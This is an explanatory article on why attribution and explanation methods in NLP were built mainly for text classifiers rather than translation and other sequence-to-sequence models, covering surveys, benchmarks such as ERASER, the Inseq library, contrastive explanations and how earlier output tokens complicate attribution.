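# Why explanation methods are mostly built for sequence classifiers rather than sequence-to-sequence models

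## The two kinds of model and what it means to explain each

A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and produces an output. The output doesn't show which input words it depended on. Explanation methods try to show this, most often by scoring how much each input word contributed. Researchers developed most of these methods for models that read a text and give it a single label, and far fewer for models that read one text and write another, as translation systems do.

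A *sequence classifier* reads a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and outputs one label from a fixed set. For example, a sentiment classifier reads a film review and outputs "positive" or "negative". The model computes a score for each label c from the input x, converts it into a probability, p(c | x), and outputs the most probable label. It runs this computation once per text, regardless of length.

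A *sequence-to-sequence model* reads one sequence and writes another, whose length is not fixed in advance. In machine translation, the classic case, the model reads a source text and writes a target text. Summarisation has the same form. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) set out the general approach in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*. They objected that existing neural networks needed inputs and outputs of a known, fixed size, which ruled out problems like translation.

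### How a translation system writes

A classifier can hold a probability for every label it might output. A translation system cannot do the same for every possible French sentence, because there is no end to them. Sutskever and colleagues therefore split the probability of a whole translation into a chain of smaller ones:

p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

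Here x is the source and y₁ to yₙ are the target tokens. Each factor is a choice from a fixed vocabulary (80,000 French words in their system), so a single factor is much like the output of a classifier with a very long list of labels. The difference is that every choice after the first also takes as input the target tokens already written, called the *prefix*, which appear to the right of the bar.

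To translate a sentence, one part of the model, the encoder, reads the source and converts it into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Another part, the decoder, takes those vectors and the prefix, which is empty at the start, and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. The system picks a token, adds it to the prefix and runs the decoder again, until it picks a special end-of-sentence token.

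The simplest rule is to pick the most probable token every time. Sutskever and colleagues also used beam search, which keeps several candidate prefixes, extends each with every possible word and discards all but the most probable results. Keeping twelve candidates instead of one modestly raised the BLEU score of their best set of networks, from 33.0 to 34.8. BLEU measures, on a scale of 0 to 100, how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

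The same formula works on text that the model did not write. In *forced decoding*, a researcher feeds the decoder a fixed target, token by token, and records the probability it gives each one. This lets researchers analyze a human translation as well as the model's own.

In the 2014 system, the encoder had to compress the entire source into one vector. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) removed that bottleneck with *attention*. At each step, the decoder computes a weight for every source position and uses the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions. The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, uses attention throughout. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the encoder-decoder transformer as having separate attention modules that relate source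 tokens to one another, target tokens to one another, and target tokens to the source.

Most of today's general-purpose language models, including the GPT models, are *decoder-only*, meaning they have no separate encoder. The source and the prefix form one long sequence, and a single kind of attention handles every relation within it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shift away from encoder-decoder models to the success of the GPT models, not to any limitation of the older design. In their comparison, at sizes up to about 8 billion parameters, encoder-decoder models matched or beat decoder-only ones on various tasks after instruction tuning, though decoder-only models used computing power more efficiently in pretraining. The two designs are also closely related, and *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) treats the decoder-only model as an encoder-decoder whose two halves share their parameters.

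Translation has also moved to large language models. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 round of WMT, a yearly translation competition, that used large language models both to generate a pool of candidate translations for each source segment and to vote for the best one. "Sequence-to-sequence" is therefore best taken as a description of what a model does, and it covers a chat model asked to translate a sentence. The same chat model can serve as a classifier if its whole answer is the word "positive". In a decoder-only model, the instruction, the source and the prefix are all in one input, so whoever explains the output has to mark the borders between them.

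### Attribution

An *attribution* is a score for how much one input token contributed to one output. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of explanation methods, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) write the general form as E(x, c), a function that takes an input x and a class c and returns one number per input token. They stress that the function can explain only a single output number, "one class at one timestep". Explaining a translation therefore requires applying the function again for every target token.

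Explanation methods fall into three main families, all available in *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), a software library for attributing generated text. In the formulas below, S is the number to explain, such as the log-probability of a label or of the next target token.

*Gradient methods* measure how sharply S changes when the vector xᵢ that stands for token i changes slightly:

aᵢ = ‖∂S / ∂xᵢ‖

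A gradient can fall almost to zero once a model fits its data well, even for a word that matters. Integrated gradients, a popular refinement, averages the gradient over many points on a straight line from an uninformative input to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs.

*Perturbation methods* remove or mask a token and record how far S falls:

aᵢ = S(x) − S(x without token i)

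*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied this to the log-likelihood of the correct label. LIME, another method in the family, masks many random subsets of the tokens, fits a linear model to the results, and uses that model's weights as the scores.

*Attention methods* use the weights that the model computes anyway. For target token t and source token i,

aₜᵢ = exp(eₜᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₜₖ)

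where eₜᵢ is the model's own measure of how well source position i matches the target position it is about to fill. The weights for one target token add up to 1. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted them and found patterns that make linguistic sense. When their system translated "the man" as "l'homme", the article "l'" drew weight from "man" as well as from "the", as it should, since the form of a French article depends on the noun after it. The objection to attention is that a large weight need not mean a large effect. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) makes the point directly: attention scores do not measure the causal influence of an input token on the output.

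The families also differ in what they require. Gradients and attention weights come from inside the model, and companies that sell access to a model over the internet do not expose them. Perturbation works without them, but *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) says that perturbation requires a prohibitive amount of computation for generated text.

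Different methods can give very different explanations of the same prediction. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to a sentiment classifier's prediction for one film-review sentence. A plain gradient method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, integrated gradients put it in the middle, and both LIME and a method that multiplies the gradient by the input gave it the lowest. A developer who suspected that the classifier was reacting to famous names could not have confirmed or ruled that out from these four results.

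### Faithfulness and plausibility

People easily confuse two standards for choosing between such methods. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and *plausibility* is how well it agrees with what people expect. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers should define and test the two separately, and use an invented case to show how an explanation can be useful to people without being faithful at all.

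Suppose a system explains a model's output by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the silly ones, and their decisions will improve, even though the highlights don't show how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

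An explanation can also be faithful and look absurd. Bastings and colleagues deliberately created such cases by adding artificial examples to the training data of sentiment and toxicity classifiers. In the simplest version, a made-up token, "#0" or "#1", determined the label regardless of the rest of the text. Classifiers trained on this data scored close to 100% on test texts that all contained the planted tokens, while classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. The planted tokens must therefore have driven the predictions, so a faithful method has to rank them above "wonderful" and "dull", even though a reader who didn't know about the set-up would take that ranking for a bug.

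It is fairly clear what a plausible explanation of a classifier's output would be, because there is one prediction and a person could pick out a few words as the reason for it. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) point out in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* that this is harder for generated text, where every token is a prediction and somebody has to decide which ones deserve an explanation. Words with the same meaning, such as "PC" and "computer", can also fit the same position, so an attribution may partly reflect a choice between synonyms.

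### One sentence, two explanations

A small example shows what each kind of explanation contains. All the scores in it are invented, and each word counts as one token.

A sentiment classifier labels "The nurse is tired" as "negative". The explanation is four scores, which are easy to take in at a glance: 0.02 for "The", 0.08 for "nurse", 0.05 for "is" and 0.85 for "tired".

Given the same sentence, a translation system outputs "L' infirmière est fatiguée". Explaining this output requires a table with a column for each token the model generated.

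| Input token | L' | infirmière | est | fatiguée |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The (source) | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| nurse (source) | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| is (source) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| tired (source) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| L' (prefix) | – | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| infirmière (prefix) | – | – | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| est (prefix) | – | – | – | 0.08 |

The upper four rows are the *attribution map*: four source tokens by four target tokens, sixteen scores. The lower three rows hold six more. They form a triangle because the prefix grows as the model writes: it was empty before "L'" and three tokens long before "fatiguée". With m source tokens and n target tokens the count is m × n + n(n − 1)/2. (A real system would also write an end-of-sentence token, which would add a column.)

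The column for "fatiguée" is interesting because the word takes its meaning from "tired" but its feminine ending from "infirmière", which the model itself wrote. English "nurse" has no grammatical gender, whereas French requires a choice between "infirmier" and "infirmière", and the adjective must agree with the noun, as *FairTranslate* (2025) sets out. The article "L'" fits either noun, so the gender was not fixed until the model wrote "infirmière". If the prefix had been "L' infirmier est", the correct adjective would have been "fatigué" for the same English sentence.

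The English noun still affects the ending indirectly, through the French noun. *Automatically Identifying Gender Issues in Machine Translation using Perturbations* (2020) gives two English sentences that differ in one word. With "counselor", the French translation has the masculine "conseiller", and with "nurse", it has the feminine "infirmière". In the invented table, "nurse" gets only 0.09 for "fatiguée" because the scores in that column are calculated with "infirmière" already in place. To find the influence of "nurse" on the ending, a reader has to look two columns back, at the scores for "infirmière".

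Real attributions are similarly hard to interpret. Sarti and colleagues used the Inseq library to examine a system that translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as "De leraar verliest zijn baan", turning "her" into "his". For the wrong pronoun "zijn", the English word "teacher" scored 0.03, while the Dutch "leraar" (a male teacher), which the model had just written, scored 0.13. This is consistent with the model following its earlier choice of a masculine noun. But "her", the word the model got wrong, had the highest score for "zijn", at 0.21. A high score shows that a token mattered to the output, but not whether the model used it correctly.

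The prefix is not a minor input in general, either. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) found that, on 120 short questions to a decoder-only model, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution, compared with 25% for the question.

In their 2021 survey, Madsen and colleagues noted that most explanation methods were made for classifiers. They suspected that explaining written output depends more on interactive visualisation, and asked authors whose methods suit both kinds of model to test them on at least one sequence-to-sequence model. How large is the imbalance, and which reasons for it are sound? What have tests on translation shown about explanation methods that tests on classifiers could not?

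## How large the imbalance is in surveys, benchmarks and software

The claim that most explanation methods are for classifiers comes from a review by Madsen and colleagues. They sorted the methods into ten types according to what each one shows a person, and for most of them noted whether they could also explain a sequence-to-sequence model. Many of their examples are film reviews labeled positive or negative, because most methods apply to problems of that kind.

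### The 2021 survey, type by type

| Type of explanation | What a person sees | Does it work for written output? |
|---|---|---|
| Input features | How much each input token mattered | Yes, one output token at a time |
| Adversarial examples | A rewording that makes the model give a wrong label | Not easily |
| Influential examples | Training examples that affected the output | No clear verdict |
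| Counterfactuals | An edited text that deserves, and gets, a different label | No |
| Natural language | A sentence that gives a reason | Yes |
| Concepts | How an idea such as gender affects the output | Yes, one output token at a time |
| Vocabulary | How the model relates words to one another | Often |
| Ensembles | A few explained examples that represent the whole model | Depends on the method; no for SP-LIME |
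| Linguistic information | Which facts about grammar the model has picked up | Yes for structural probes, mostly no for behavioural ones |
| Rules | General rules for one aspect of the model | No for SEAR |

Attribution methods, which fall under "input features", carry over to sequence-to-sequence models because a researcher can run them once per target token. Madsen and colleagues warn that this repetition may not adequately capture how tokens act in combination.

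Adversarial examples and counterfactuals both depend on a class. Suppose a classifier labels the phrase "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" as positive. Replacing "best" with "finest" keeps the meaning, so if the label flips to negative, the new phrase is an adversarial example. Replacing "best" with "worst" changes the correct label, so if the model's label changes too, the new phrase is a counterfactual. A translation has no class to change. For adversarial examples, Madsen and colleagues suggest running the translations through a classifier for offensive text and looking for source sentences that flip its label, but this again amounts to explaining a classifier. They suggest no similar workaround for counterfactuals.

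SP-LIME and SEAR, two methods that summarise a whole model, also assume a classifier. LIME can score the source tokens for each target token, but SP-LIME requires one label per text. It picks a few texts whose LIME scores together cover the most important words. SEAR looks for word swaps that often flip a label and turns them into rules. It requires classes because it starts from adversarial examples, which also require them.

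Vocabulary explanations and structural probes transfer easily to sequence-to-sequence models because they don't involve the output. A vocabulary explanation might plot the vectors that stand for words to show which words lie close together, and both kinds of model have these vectors. A structural probe is a small classifier trained to read a grammatical property off the model's internal vectors. In an early case, Shi and others probed a sequence-to-sequence model for parts of speech, tense and voice. But neither method explains why a model wrote a particular word. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a review of interpretability research, notes that probes can detect a property that a model encodes but doesn't use.

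A "yes" in the table means that a method can run on written output, not that anyone has tested it there. For example, CAGE trains a language model to write reasons for answers. Madsen and colleagues say that it is not limited to classifiers because the answer could be any text, but its developers used multiple-choice questions. The concept method in the survey compares the probabilities of "she" and "he" after "The nurse said that". This looks at one token, and Madsen and colleagues observe that it would work just as well on a pure classifier. Polyjuice and MiCE even use models that write text, GPT-2 and T5, to produce counterfactuals that explain classifiers.

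Madsen and colleagues added that even the few methods that apply to sequence-to-sequence models often weren't made for that purpose. They considered this a practical problem because people use these models widely, for instance for translation. They mostly wanted more methods for such models. As a fallback, they asked authors for the extra test, which requires only another experiment, not a new method.

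We can't tell from their survey how large the imbalance was, though, because it includes no counts. They chose methods to represent each type, and left out much of the work on input features and linguistic information because those literatures were large enough to outweigh the rest. Yet both of these types carry over, at least partly, to translation. The survey also covers only methods that explain a model after training, and includes attention, which came out of translation research, only for comparison. These choices may have made the field look more tied to classifiers than it was.

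### Counts of papers and datasets

*Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 33 papers from 2007 to early 2022 on models that justify their output in words, either extracted from the input or newly written. Two of the papers were about translation. Sixteen were about sentiment analysis, text classification, fact-checking or natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), tasks whose output is normally a label. Of the rest, five were about reading comprehension, four were about commonsense reasoning and six covered several tasks.

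The imbalance is greater in the data that researchers use to train and test explanations. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) lists 65 datasets that pair examples with explanations, mostly from human annotators. Only one of them, SCAT, is for translation, and none is for summarisation. In 24 of the datasets, the explanation consists of highlighted parts of the input. Judging by the tasks listed, 14 of these 24 are for tasks whose output is a label, such as the sentiment of a review or the truth of a claim. Eight are for question answering, one is for ranking web pages, and the last is SCAT. The paper defines an explanation as the reason an input received its label, a definition that fits translation only if each word is treated as a label.

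An earlier count is less lopsided. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) examined 50 papers from four major conferences between 2013 and 2019. Question answering was the most common topic, with nine papers, and translation was not in the top three. But the survey's references include work on diagnosing translation models and a 2017 method by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola for explaining sequence-to-sequence models without using their internals.

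Danilevsky and colleagues found their papers by searching titles for words like "explainability" and "transparent", and acknowledged that this might miss some. It probably misses translation papers especially. *Quantifying the Overlap* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer, 2025) cites several studies of translation systems that examine which source word each target word corresponds to. Researchers in that tradition tend to call this "word alignment", which a search for "explainable" will not find. The true share of work on translation is therefore probably higher than these surveys suggest, though it would take a great many missing papers to close a gap of two against sixteen.

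The gap also depends on the type of explanation. Rationale extraction selects a short passage from the input as the reason for an output. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers usually apply it to sentiment analysis and document classification, but the paper's example of attribution is a translation. This fits the 2021 survey, where attribution was one of the types that could also be used on sequence-to-sequence models.

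*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* is a much larger survey. It used a language model to select and sort the relevant papers from 14,676 retrieved, which left 2,009. A manual check of a sample of 100 found over 90% of the annotations correct. The survey recorded each paper's research field and type of method, but did not report whether the model under study gave a label or wrote a text. So there is good evidence that classifiers dominated, but no reliable figure for the size of the imbalance.

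### Why classifiers were the easy test bed

Testing an explanation method on a classifier takes little preparation. Public datasets already supply texts with correct labels, and annotators mark the words that justify each label, called the *rationale*. A researcher can then run any attribution method on a trained classifier and test its plausibility by measuring how much its top-scoring words overlap with the rationale. The researcher can also use the same data to test faithfulness, by deleting the top-scoring words and checking whether the prediction changes.

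Some rationales needed no new annotation. For the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film reviews, crowdworkers had judged the sentiment of individual phrases as well as whole sentences. Other researchers could merge the phrases that shared the review's label and use them as its rationale. In MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, annotators had marked the sentences that supported each answer so that its creators could verify that every question required more than one sentence, and these marks were later used as rationales.

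ERASER (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning), a benchmark that DeYoung and others introduced in 2020, combined datasets with rationales for tasks including sentiment classification, question answering and fact verification. Some of the older rationales were incomplete. An annotator might mark "extraordinarily horrendous" in a film review but skip the reviewer's refusal to "waste any more words on it", which also shows that the review is negative. An attribution method that gave the skipped remark a high score would be penalized even though it was correct. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović's list, the ERASER team collected fuller rationales for 200 film reviews, 199 yes-or-no questions and 125 examples of drawing conclusions from evidence. Annotating only about 500 examples could improve the test for every method run on those tasks.

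The type of model in a study can be a poor guide to what the study tests. Gurrapu and colleagues describe FiD-Ex, which uses sequence-to-sequence models to write an answer and its explanation together. Its developers tested it on fact verification and question answering from the ERASER benchmark, but a count by model design would still group it with translation systems.

Annotating rationales takes more work for translation than for classification, since each target word may need its own. Experts annotated about 14,000 examples of document-level translation for SCAT, the only explanation dataset Wiegreffe and Marasović knew of that was not in English. Word alignments are another source of reference answers for translation, but they show which words correspond, which isn't always the same as which words the model used.

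In *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) wrote that methods for explaining text were mostly tailored to classification, and that they knew of no comprehensive benchmark of altered sentences for testing such methods on text generation. They proposed building one from pairs of sentences that differ in a single decisive word. In one example, two unfinished sentences both end with "however she also tends to be", but one calls a grandmother "loving" and the other calls her "strict". The change should alter the next word, so a good explanation of that word should give the changed adjective a high score.

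This proposal would take more work than labelling a set of reviews. Amara and colleagues want linguists to choose the decisive words and design the changes, while readers help select the outputs worth explaining. They exclude some outputs, such as function words that depend little on what came before. Each test concerns only one next word, the part of text generation that most resembles classification, so a method could pass every test without anyone checking its explanation of a complete sentence.

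The same habit appears in research software and in work by the survey's first author, Madsen. ferret, a tool for comparing explanation methods, does not support models that write text. The Inseq paper by Sarti and colleagues cites four examples of attribution research on classification, including a 2022 paper by Madsen and others. Attribution was a natural candidate for the extra test the survey recommended, because the survey had found it suitable for both kinds of model. One paper doesn't establish a pattern, but it suggests that convenience mattered even to people who had noticed the problem.

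### Software for generated text

Sarti and colleagues say generated text has been neglected partly because of a lack of dedicated tools, and they wrote Inseq to fill the gap. Only a few of the tools they reviewed could attribute generated text. LIT, a graphical tool for analyzing models, required users to write their own code to connect models from Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library, which Inseq supports. Ecco, which specializes in visualizing a model's internals, began to support encoder-decoder models while Inseq was in development. ERASER, ferret and two other popular tools did not support encoder-decoder models.

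Inseq takes over the steps that a classifier doesn't require:

1. It generates a target text, or accepts one from the user and applies forced decoding.
2. It runs the chosen attribution method for each target token, with or without the prefix among the inputs.
3. It merges the scores. Attribution methods often give one score for each number in a token's vector, and a word like "Explanation" may consist of two tokens, "Expl" and "anation". Inseq can combine all of these into one score per word.
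4. It displays the finished attribution map or saves it for further analysis.

A user can do this in about three lines of code. Inseq can also attribute the difference between two possible outputs, for example to show which inputs made "he" more likely than "she". It works with encoder-decoder and decoder-only models, and can load large models at lower numerical precision to save memory.

Inseq takes most of its attribution methods from Captum, an existing general attribution library. They include integrated gradients, LIME and the plain gradient, which Simonyan and others had used on image classifiers in 2013. Captum added its own functions for generative language models in late 2023. These tools made the 2021 recommendation much easier to follow, because anyone with an attribution method for classifiers could now apply it to a translation system without first writing the loop over target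 tokens.

But an attribution map produced by software is not necessarily correct. In one demonstration, Sarti and colleagues gave a Turkish-to-English translation system 49 sentences of the form "O bir …", each with a different occupation. The Turkish pronoun "o" has no gender, so the system had to choose one. It wrote "she" in only five translations. To test whether the system relied more on the occupation word when the occupation had a strong gender stereotype, the researchers compared the word's attribution with how far the occupation's US workforce departs from an even split between men and women.

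The answer depended on the method. The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 with the plain gradient and 0.22 with the gradient multiplied by the input, both weak but statistically significant. With integrated gradients it was 0.09, which was not significant. Sarti and colleagues saw the two significant results as support for the intuition that stereotyped occupations carry more weight in the choice of pronoun. That may be true, but the experiment can't show which method was right, because nobody knew in advance how much the system relied on each word. If integrated gradients was the most faithful of the three, the effect may be much smaller than the other two methods suggest.

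### Whether the claim still holds in 2026

*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* reports that the share of interpretability papers in natural language processing that used large language models rose from 2.5% in 2022 to 66.7% in 2024. This does not necessarily mean that research on generated text increased, because a paper that used a large language model as a classifier would also count towards the 66.7%.

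The kind of explanation also changed. Among papers from 2023 and 2024, attribution accounted for 37.4% of those without large language models but only 19.4% of those with them. Natural-language explanations accounted for 10.9% and 30.8%, respectively. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* gives as a reason that many older methods explain a single decision, whereas a generated text is a series of decisions. Asking a model to explain itself in a sentence or two avoids having to interpret hundreds of attribution scores, but such explanations have a poor reputation for faithfulness. Some of the apparent progress on generated text may therefore come from researchers switching to an easier form of explanation rather than from solving the problem for attribution.

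As late as 2025, Nourbakhsh and colleagues wrote that attribution research had paid comparatively little attention to sequence-to-sequence models. As the 2021 survey had asked researchers to do, they used Inseq to produce attribution maps for four language pairs and compared three methods by their effect on translation quality. *Explainability in Practice* (2025), a survey organised by application, includes an earlier study that computed word importance in translation systems for three language pairs and measured how BLEU changed when the researchers altered the input. Another entry, on detecting translation errors, doesn't count as an example because the models it explains estimate the quality of existing translations and don't generate text.

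Newer explanation methods are increasingly designed for text generation, and such methods are no longer rare. Nguyen's 2026 study examines how much a model relies on its own earlier tokens, a question that doesn't apply to classifiers because they have no earlier output. The 2026 work on attributing whole sentences from black-box language models was also designed for text generation.

The 2021 claim still fairly describes the methods and test data that the field built up over the previous decade. It describes new research less well, and researchers no longer lack software for attribution. They still lack a widely shared test for generated text, comparable to ERASER, with reference answers for checking attribution maps. Labels and rationales supplied those answers for classifiers, but for a translation, researchers first have to decide what a correct explanation of a sequence would be.

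## What changes when the output is a sequence

In the definition of an attribution by Madsen and colleagues, E(x, c), c is a single class. A classifier's label fills that place, but a translation has a probability for every target token. Taking logarithms turns the product of these probabilities into a sum:

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The log-probability of a 25-token translation is the sum of 25 token log-probabilities, and any of these terms or their total could count as "the output". *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) adapts the definition of attribution to generated text by replacing the class with the whole generated sequence. But that definition requires only that a score reflect influence on the sequence, so someone still has to decide how to measure that influence.

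Walker and Ewetz (2025) point out in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that researchers can still apply a classifier's method to one term at a time. Even *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), a method designed for models that write text, explains the log-probability of a single token. The formal difficulty is choosing a number that fits the question someone is asking.

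### Four numbers to explain

| Number | Question it answers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of one token | Why is this word here? | Token probabilities |
| Log-probability of the whole sequence | Why this translation? | Token probabilities |
| Difference between two tokens' scores | Why this word and not that one? | Token scores and a chosen alternative |
| Similarity of a new output to the old one | Which parts of the source hold this translation in place? | Only the output text |

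The log-probability of one token is the closest match to a classifier's label, but one must still choose whether to score both the source and the prefix or only the source. Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Scoring both gives "Le chien est" much of the credit for "noir", because a French adjective is likely to come next, while scoring only the source gives most of it to "black". Both maps are correct, but someone who wants to know where the meaning of "noir" came from needs the source-only map.

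The log-probability of the whole sequence restores a single number. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the sum above. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, divide it by the number of tokens:

S(x) = (1/n) × [log p(y₁ | x) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here y is always the original output, while x can be an altered input. If n is 1, the formula gives the log-probability of a label, so a classifier is the shortest case. The explanation has one score per source token, as it does for a classifier.

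Explaining the output as a single sum loses the link between particular source and output words. With some methods, including those based on Shapley values (a rule from game theory for dividing credit), a source word's score for the sum equals the sum of its scores for each output word. If the invented scores for "The nurse is tired" came from such a method, adding up each source row would give 1.32 for "nurse", 0.71 for "is", 0.63 for "The" and 0.57 for "tired". "Tired" scores lowest even though it supplied the meaning of "fatiguée", and the four totals don't show that the two words are connected.

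### Explaining one word against another

A single token's probability also reflects several decisions at once. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example of GPT-2 continuing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". The next word has to be a verb, take the "-ing" form and describe something dogs do. A common gradient method gives the highest score to "from", which explains the "-ing" form but not the choice of "bark" as the verb.

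Yin and Neubig therefore compare the predicted token, the *target*, with an alternative, the *foil*. With q as the model's score for a token, the perturbation version of their method is:

aᵢ = [q(target) − q(foil)] with the full input − [q(target) − q(foil)] without token i

The gradient versions replace S in the earlier formulas with q(target) − q(foil), so evidence that supports both words equally cancels out. The explanation highlights "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

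To test this, they used pairs of English sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself", so a good explanation should rank "teenagers" first. They scored each method by averaging 1 divided by the rank of the correct word, so a perfect score is 1. On pairs that test the gender of words like "herself", the contrastive version of the perturbation method scored 0.96 on GPT-2, up from 0.76 for the original version.

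The contrastive version wasn't always better. For agreement between words like "this" and the noun that follows, it lowered the score of a gradient method on GPT-2 from 0.98 to 0.60. In those sentences, the deciding word comes immediately before the prediction, where the ordinary version tends to put its highest score, so the ordinary version may have been right only because of the word's position. Yin and Neubig found that contrastive explanations usually gained more when the deciding word was further away.

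They also had ten graduate students in machine learning guess which of two words GPT-2 had assigned a higher probability. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with a gradient explanation and 65.6% with its contrastive version. These are small gains on a task where random guessing gives 50%. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, no type of explanation raised their accuracy above 52.3%.

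Yin and Neubig extended the method to translation, the kind of test called for in the 2021 survey, but only in an appendix with five English-to-French examples and no measurements. In one, the system was translating "You cannot bring your dog here" and had reached "Vous ne pouvez pas amener". The ordinary explanation of why "votre" came next highlighted only English words. The contrastive explanation of why the system chose "votre" over the informal "ton" also highlighted "Vous" and "pouvez", the French words that had set the polite tone. English "your" doesn't mark politeness, so an explanation that covered only the source would have missed the reason.

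In the nurse example, comparing "fatiguée" with "fatigué" should highlight "infirmière", while comparing it with "contente" ("happy") should highlight "tired". The reader has to choose the foil. A classifier supplies the alternatives. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) illustrates contrastive explanation with a question that has four possible answers, so "by train" has only three foils. With a vocabulary of 80,000 words, every position in a translation has 79,999 foils. The comparison is also complicated in practice because "fatigué" and "fatiguée" may begin with the same token and differ only in a later one.

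The number of useful foils is probably much smaller. Yin and Neubig compared frequent words with 10,000 foils each and found that foils with similar grammar or meaning often had similar explanations. For example, when the target was "he", the foils "she", "her" and "hers" fell into one group. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) later applied contrastive explanation to a method that tracks contributions through the model's layers, so it isn't limited to gradients and perturbation.

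The choice of number can change a study's findings. In the experiment with Turkish occupations, Sarti and colleagues found a weak but significant link between the occupation word's plain gradient score and gender stereotypes. They then correlated the difference between the scores for "she" and "he" with the share of women in each occupation. This correlation was zero for the occupation word and 0.23 for the Turkish pronoun "o". The two analyses used different workforce measures, so they don't contradict each other, but a reader who saw only one would get a different idea of which source word mattered.

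### Causes hidden by the prefix

Each term in the sum takes the earlier target tokens as given, which can hide a cause completely. In the nurse example, suppose that for "The nurse is tired", the model gives "infirmière" a probability of 0.9 and "infirmier" 0.1. After either noun, the matching form of the adjective gets 0.98 and the other form gets 0.02. Changing the source to "The male nurse is tired" reverses the probabilities of the two nouns.

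The measured effect of this change on "fatiguée" depends on whether the noun is held fixed. Forced decoding keeps the prefix "L' infirmière est", so the probability of "fatiguée" is 0.98 before and after the change, and the measured effect is zero. If the model generates the noun again, the probability of the feminine ending falls from 0.88 (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02) to 0.12 (0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.02). Forced decoding measures the direct effect of the source on the adjective, while free decoding, where the model generates a new output, measures the total effect, including the part that passes through the noun.

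Sarti and colleagues observed this dependence in the Dutch translation that had turned "her" into "his". When they replaced the masculine "leraar" in the prefix with the gender-neutral "leerkracht" and kept the English source the same, the probability of the correct pronoun "haar" rose by 0.20.

Some studies leave the prefix out of the map. *A Tale of Pronouns* (2023) measured how much the source pronoun contributed to the form of a translated profession, such as how much "she" contributed to the Spanish "mecánico". It attributed target words only to source words. Spanish usually puts an article, "el" or "la", before the profession, so the gender may already be fixed when the model generates the noun. A low score for "she" could then mean that the pronoun had no effect, or that it had its effect one word earlier, on the article.

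Including the prefix creates the opposite risk. Nguyen describes a developer who notices an invented fact in a summary, runs an attribution method and finds most of the score on the summary's own earlier words. The developer might conclude that the source document had nothing to do with the error. Nguyen calls this the *self-attribution fallacy*, because the scores explain only the last step. He recommends holding the prefix fixed and scoring only the document. This would measure the document's direct influence on that step, but would still miss any influence that passed through the earlier words.

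Walker and Ewetz trace that influence. Their method, CAGE, sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the scores for each generated token add up to 1. It then multiplies the scores along every route from an input token to the output and adds up the routes. The columns of the invented nurse table already add up to 1, so the method can be applied by hand:

| Route from "nurse" to "fatiguée" | Contribution |
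|---|---|
| Direct | 0.09 |
| Last step through "infirmière" | 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 |
| Last step through "est" | 0.08 × 0.27 = 0.02 |
| Last step through "L'" | 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.01 |
| Total | 0.36 |

The factors 0.80, 0.27 and 0.40 are the total influence of "nurse" on each of those French words, calculated in the same way. The score for "nurse" rises from 0.09 to 0.36, while the score for "tired" rises only from 0.45 to 0.47.

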